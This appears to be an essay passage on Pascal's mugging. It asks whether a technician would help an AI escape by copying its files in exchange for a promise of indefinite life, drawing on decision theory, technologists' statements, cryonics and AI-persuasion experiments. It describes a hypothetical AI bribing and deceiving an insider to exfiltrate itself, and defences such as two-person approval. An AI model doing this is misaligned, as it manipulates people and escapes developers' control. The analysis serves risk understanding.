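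How much she loses by keeping the policy depends on the prize. Suppose 1 offer in 1,000 is honest, and she has no other route to a long life. If the prize is a cure for ageing that adds 1,400 years, accepting has an expected value of 37.4 years in the standard case, so she would refuse even without the policy. If the prize is a million years, accepting is worth about 1,036 expected years, and the policy loses her nearly 1,000. If she would keep to the policy whatever the AI promised, because the odds were so poor, she has given up the fourth premise. Assuming her preferences are transitive, she is then timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense and has to accept the drawbacks of timidity.

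An exception for very large promises would defeat the purpose of the rule, since the AI can easily promise more. A better exception would require something a dishonest AI would find hard to imitate. She might consider an offer only if the AI made it openly, let its developers examine it, and provided some benefit she could check before she did anything in return. Many honest AIs could meet these conditions. She would then miss only the honest offers that had to stay secret.

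The AI may say that this offer is one of those, and that it will never make another. Nobody will find out whether she accepted, so accepting can't give her a bad reputation or attract more false offers. If all this is true, the incentive argument gives her no reason to refuse.

However, she has little reason to believe it. A dishonest AI can tell a thousand technicians that each of them is the only one. It may also have chosen her because it judged, from her emails or from what people like her usually do, that she was likely to accept. Being someone who really would refuse protects her from being chosen, but she isn't such a person if she privately plans to make an exception for secret offers.

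But by the time she reads the message, the AI has already chosen her, and refusing can't undo that. If she thinks only about what her choice will cause, she may decide that the policy has served its purpose and that she can safely drop it. She will find the policy easier to keep if she can't break it alone. Her employer could require two people to approve any copying of the AI's files, so a secret offer to one technician would not be enough.

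## Whether expected-value reasoners and technologists are easier to exploit

Expected-value reasoners and technologists may not be easier to exploit with an offer of indefinite life. An AI that could write to only one technician would look for the one most likely to agree. That might be someone who reasons by expected value, since the case for accepting rests on it, and technology founders have a reputation for reasoning this way. But an expected-value calculation might not favor accepting. Technologists might also reason this way less than their reputation suggests, and those who do might not act on it when their own lives are at stake.

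### Selfish and impartial reasoners

An expected-value reasoner has to accept a large enough promise only if her credence doesn't fall too quickly as the promise grows, the value of more life has no upper limit, and she has no better way to get a long life. Even then, her answer depends on whose years of life she counts.

In the standard case the technician counts only her own, and her break-even credence is about 4/N. Now suppose she is impartial and counts everyone's years equally, and that helping the AI escape adds 1% to everyone's risk of dying at once. For eight billion people with 40 years left each, the expected loss is

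8 billion × 0.01 × 40 = 3.2 billion years.

A promise of a million years to one person can't make up for that. An impartial technician should refuse it even if she is certain that the AI will keep its word.

Even slight concern for other people changes her calculation. If she cares about a stranger's year only a millionth as much as her own, the danger to everyone else counts as 3,200 of her own years, and her break-even credence for the million-year promise rises from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 310.

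However, the AI can promise the million years to everyone, so the eight billion people appear on both sides of the calculation and cancel out. She should accept if p × 8 billion × N is more than 3.2 billion, so her break-even credence is about 0.4/N. This is a tenth of the selfish figure because the risk of death is 1% here, compared with 10% for the selfish technician.

| Further years promised (N) | Selfish technician, promise to her | Impartial technician, promise to her | Impartial technician, promise to everyone |
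|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 250 | never accepts | about 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 250,000 | never accepts | about 1 in 2.5 million |
| 10 billion | about 1 in 2.5 billion | 32% | about 1 in 25 billion |
| 10^15 | 4 in 10^15 | about 1 in 310,000 | 4 in 10^16 |

Impartial people are therefore much harder to bribe with long lives for themselves, but no harder to tempt with long lives for everybody. They can still refuse the second offer if humanity is more likely to get long lives some other way.

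### A mugger who wants to save humanity

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, gives Bostrom's dialogue a sequel in which the victim is impartial. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger says a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery also runs a vaccine plant, which needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill.

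Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that his pint will make the difference. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion. But before telling the story, the mugger handed him published estimates that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, which would leave room for about ten quadrillion more lives. A one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives has an expected value of ten lives, so by Pascal's reasoning he should give the pint.

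Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly go extinct before the billion years are up. He puts the chance at 99%, and he and the mugger agree that this cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. At the mugger's figure of 20,000 days in a life, that is 2,000 days. The mugger says 200, which understates his case, but Pascal buys the pint anyway.

This mugger doesn't need magic, and he takes the size of the prize from the academic literature instead of inventing it. Pascal could still appeal to Hanson's leverage penalty and start with only a 1 in ten quadrillion chance that so many lives depend on his pint. But he would still save one life in expectation, which is a bargain at £2.

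The technician's AI could similarly claim that a rival company's AI is about to kill everyone, and that only an escaped copy of itself can prevent this. If she gives this claim one chance in a billion of being true, and ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, helping is worth ten million expected lives. Unlike a pint, an escaped AI might cause the extinction it claims to prevent. If she thinks its escape would raise the risk of extinction by even one in a million, helping would lose a thousand times as many expected lives as it would save. An impartial reasoner is therefore in more danger from requests that look harmless.

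Balfour's mugger ends by telling Pascal that every choice he makes slightly affects the risk of extinction. Driving to one shop might take him past an embassy, where he could crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a rash mood. The mugger congratulates him on the story but points out that the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal. Pascal will have to act on whichever seems larger, so anyone who can tell him vivid stories about the risks of one option can influence what he does.

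### What technologists have said

Some technologists, including Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, have publicly recommended long-odds bets. In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2015, he wrote that if there is a 10% chance of a payoff of 100 times the stake, "you should take that bet every time". The letter went out on 5 April 2016, according to Fortune's *Amazon’s Bezos Defends Corporate Culture In Letter to Shareholders* (2016).

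This is expected-value reasoning, since the bet returns ten times the stake on average. But a 10% chance is an ordinary gamble, and a large company can make many such bets, so a few winners pay for the rest. Someone who staked everything on each bet would have a 1% chance of surviving two.

Bezos also distinguished reversible decisions from irreversible ones, which he called one-way doors. He wanted small groups to make reversible decisions quickly, but thought irreversible ones should be made slowly, after deliberation and plenty of consultation. He wrote in a footnote that companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions fail before they get large. Releasing an AI is about as irreversible as a decision can be, so a technician who followed his advice would show the message to her colleagues.

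Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went much further. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on 6 January 2022 for *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler released on 9 March. Cowen asked whether a follower of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked if he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

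Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected number is about 1.22, and the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. After 100 rounds, the expected number is about 7, and the chance that anything is left is less than 1 in 10^29. These are very poor odds for a modest expected gain, and the devil's tickets seem to offer better terms.

Bankman-Fried assumed that the two Earths would not interact, since humanity might otherwise have colonised the second one anyway, and he asked how anyone could know that the game worked as described. He then set these doubts aside and answered the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

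The interview is good evidence that at least one prominent technologist, Bankman-Fried, accepted a reckless conclusion in theory. It is much weaker evidence of how he would have treated a real survival offer, because he could then have raised the doubt he set aside. He also said that he wasn't very compelled by life extension research, and he agreed with Cowen that people can replace the dead with new people quite cheaply. By his own account, then, an offer of a million years of life for himself should not have tempted him much, though a promise to create a million happy lives might have.

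FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. His career shows that a man who talked in terms of expected value could deceive other people, but it doesn't show that he was easy to deceive.

### Whether his views were typical

Bankman-Fried was a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, had presented him as a positive example on its podcast. In November 2022 it added a note to the episode saying it no longer endorsed that portrayal.

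In career advice quoted in *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), the same organisation recommends being risk-averse about most personal goals, because ten times as much money won't make anyone ten times happier. But it says bigger risks can make sense for someone trying to do good, because helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on *risk aversion* likewise suggests that altruists should perhaps be close to risk-neutral, and lists consequences such as choosing riskier careers and giving to only one charity.

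Someone who followed this advice could turn down the AI's personal offer and still buy Balfour's pint. But the advice on personal goals is about money, and a selfish reasoner who valued all years equally would reject the comparison with a tenfold salary.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* points out that many people also join the movement because they want to be highly confident that they are doing good and not wasting their money on charities that don't work. These donors have little in common with someone who would bet the Earth on a coin flip.

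All of this evidence concerns what people say others should do or what attracts them to a movement, not how they behave. Surveys of effective altruists' own attitudes to risk are hard to find, and two famous founders are a poor sample of technologists. Founders become famous partly because their risky bets paid off, and the public hears less from those who made the same bets and lost. It is therefore plausible that some technologists reason by expected value at moderate odds, but it is unknown whether they do so at odds of one in a million.

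### How ordinary people treat small chances

To say that technologists are easier to exploit is to compare them with other people, and ordinary people don't treat small chances sensibly either. Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* describes an experiment in which people were willing to pay an average of $10 for a 5% chance of $100, twice its expected value, but only $63 for a 90% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $90. They seemed to give the small probability too much weight and the large one too little.

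The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula for this pattern in 1992. For gains, they replaced a probability p with the weight

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

A chance of 1 in 1,000 gets a weight of about 0.014, or 14 times its actual size. The exaggeration grows as the probability shrinks. One in a million counts as about 1 in 4,600, and one in 100 million as about 1 in 76,000.

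Their theory also includes two forms of caution. A gain of x counts as x^0.88, so a gain twice as large counts somewhat less than twice as much, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Suppose a technician who fits this theory exactly gets the million-year offer.

1. Losing her 40 years counts as 2.25 × 40^0.88, or about 58.
2. The formula for losses is slightly different and turns the 10% risk of death into about 17%, so the risk counts as about 9.8.
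3. A million years counts as about 190,000.
4. She breaks even when the weight on the promise is 9.8 divided by 190,000, or about 1 in 19,000. This corresponds to a credence of about 1 in 11 million.

An expected-value reasoner needs a credence of at least 1 in 250,000 to accept the same offer. If the formula held at such low probabilities, the AI would do better to approach an ordinary person, who would accept a promise that seemed over 40 times less likely.

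Tversky and Kahneman's formula may well not hold for very small probabilities. They fitted it to choices about money at probabilities of 1% and above, and had written in 1979 that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them. In later experiments, people who learned the odds by trying a gamble repeatedly, instead of reading them, tended to give rare outcomes too little weight. An AI's promise fits neither kind of experiment, because nobody can state its odds or try it more than once. Still, the formula does show that rejecting expected value doesn't protect people who replace it with something that inflates small chances.

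### Chances of saving lives

Yeo's own study asked for moral judgments about other people's lives. He recruited 400 Americans online and kept the 201 who passed an attention check. Some imagined a captain who finds 50 people stranded on an island and can either save five for certain or take a 10% chance of saving all 50. Others imagined that the captain could save 45 for certain or take a 90% chance of saving all 50. Another group considered a factory accident in which a bystander could spread a toxic gas among 50 people or concentrate it on a few. Participants said whether the captain or bystander had to choose the safe option, had to choose the risky one, or could choose either.

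Insisting on the safe option was the least popular answer in both stories, and participants' judgments did not depend on the size of the probabilities. This is weak evidence, with only about 100 usable answers per story, but it suggests that effective altruists are not unusual in tolerating risk when lives are at stake. A 10% chance is still 100,000 times larger than one in a million.

People may also respond less to the size of a prize than an expected-value reasoner would. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports an experiment that asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority. Some of them first answered a similar question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, because the researchers hoped the comparison would make the larger stakes more vivid.

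Someone who counted only expected deaths would give equal priority to a danger to the city and a danger to eight billion people that was 1/8,000 as likely. The exercise didn't change how highly participants ranked the prevention of extinction. If people are as unmoved by large promises as by large disasters, the AI would gain little by raising its offer from a million years to a billion. They might still accept the offer of a million years for other reasons.

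None of these experiments combined a tiny probability with an enormous benefit, as a Pascal's mugging does, and direct tests of that combination are hard to find.

### Cryonics as a test

Cryonics is the closest thing to a survival offer that people can buy today. A company freezes a customer's body or brain after death, in the hope that future doctors can revive her. The company asks for money instead of help with an escape, and the customer risks little beyond the fee because she will already be dead when she is frozen.

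The economist David Friedman, in *Low Probability Gambles*, explains why he joined Alcor, one of the organisations that do this. He starts from the principle that a rational person maximises expected utility, and lists what has to go right:

- he dies of something that leaves his brain intact;
- someone realises that he is a member and contacts Alcor;
- Alcor reaches his body before it suffers irreversible damage;
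- medicine advances far enough to revive him and cure whatever killed him;
- Alcor survives until then and can still keep its commitment;
- somebody decides to revive him.

Friedman also has to wake up in a world that he prefers to being dead. If each of the six steps had an even chance, the chance of all six succeeding would be 1 in 64. He doesn't know whether the true figure is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. He thinks membership is worth the price at 10% but not at 0.01%.

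Friedman expects that doctors who could revive him could also cure ageing, so success might give him something like 1,400 more years. At the lower figure, a 0.01% chance of this is worth about 51 days, and it isn't strange to think a large fee is too much for that. But if he hoped for a million years and valued them all equally, the same chance would be worth 100 years and he should pay almost anything. So although he accepts expected utility, he doesn't let an almost unlimited prize override long odds. A mugger who needed him to act on a one-in-a-million chance would be offering odds a hundred times lower than those he has already refused.

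He does take much smaller chances seriously when acting on them takes very little effort. One day he was about to walk to the mailbox without the medallion that tells doctors to call Alcor, and wondered whether to go back upstairs for it. He reasoned that if membership was worth its price, the medallion was worth at least that price multiplied by the chance of dying on the walk. With a price of $100,000 and a chance of 1 in 10 million, that is one cent. He went back for it, and asks whether he should have. A mugger might get more out of him with small requests than with large ones.

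One member's essay can't show how expected-value reasoners behave in general. Membership numbers can't either, because someone who signs up thinking there is a 10% chance of revival is taking an ordinary gamble. A useful survey would record each person's estimate as well as their decision. If many people joined at estimates of one in a million because the prize was so large, that would suggest they could be mugged. If most people who gave cryonics a 5% chance and valued all years equally didn't join, that would suggest the reverse, since they would be turning down an expected gain of 70 years (5% of 1,400).

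Yudkowsky had no satisfactory answer to the mugger in his own thought experiment, but still would not pay. Alexander knew of nobody who lived as if the argument were sound. These are also statements, but they suggest that someone can find the argument hard to answer and still refuse to follow it.

### Persuasion by AI

An AI that can persuade people doesn't have to rely on anybody's theory of choice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive current systems are in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position before and after chatting with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds. The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. Their lead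 over the debaters was 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and some had an unrelated conversation. Compared with the unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

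Nobody in these experiments received a survival offer or risked more than a £1 bonus. Save the Children is a real charity that can do what it says. The researchers told the AI to explain how individual donations lead to measurable results, so the donors were responding to a believable benefit rather than a one in a million chance.

The way the AI persuaded people is more troubling for the technician. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. An AI that wanted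 the technician's help could give her many plausible details about ageing research, and she might not notice which were false.

Knowing more about an issue gave people only limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't show exactly how easy either group was to persuade, but they give technologists no reason to assume they would be immune.

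The effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up after a median of ten months. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the donors a new decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. This fading matters little here, because the AI needs the technician only long enough to copy some files, and she can't undo that when the effect wears off.

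The best reason to think that an expected-value reasoner is the easier target is that she needs less persuading. Most people would probably risk their lives for the AI's promise only if they believed the AI was likely to keep it. The reasoner who values all years equally needs to believe only that the chance is better than 1 in 250,000, so an AI that can shift people's beliefs at all has to shift hers much less. She can be exploited while still thinking that the AI's story is almost certainly false, whereas ordinary fraud generally depends on the victim believing the story.

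But this is an inference from her theory. Researchers do not seem to have made survival offers to people who reason by expected value and compared their responses with everyone else's. They could test the inference without promising longer life, by offering tiny chances of large prizes and raising the prize as the odds get worse.

Experiments on this question would have to separate the effect of the theory from people's wish to please the experimenter. *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, a study of donations, controlled for this by having some participants read an introduction to expected-value reasoning before choosing between charities, while others read about "midontic decision-theory", which the researchers had made up. If both texts changed people's choices equally, expected-value reasoning would not explain the change.
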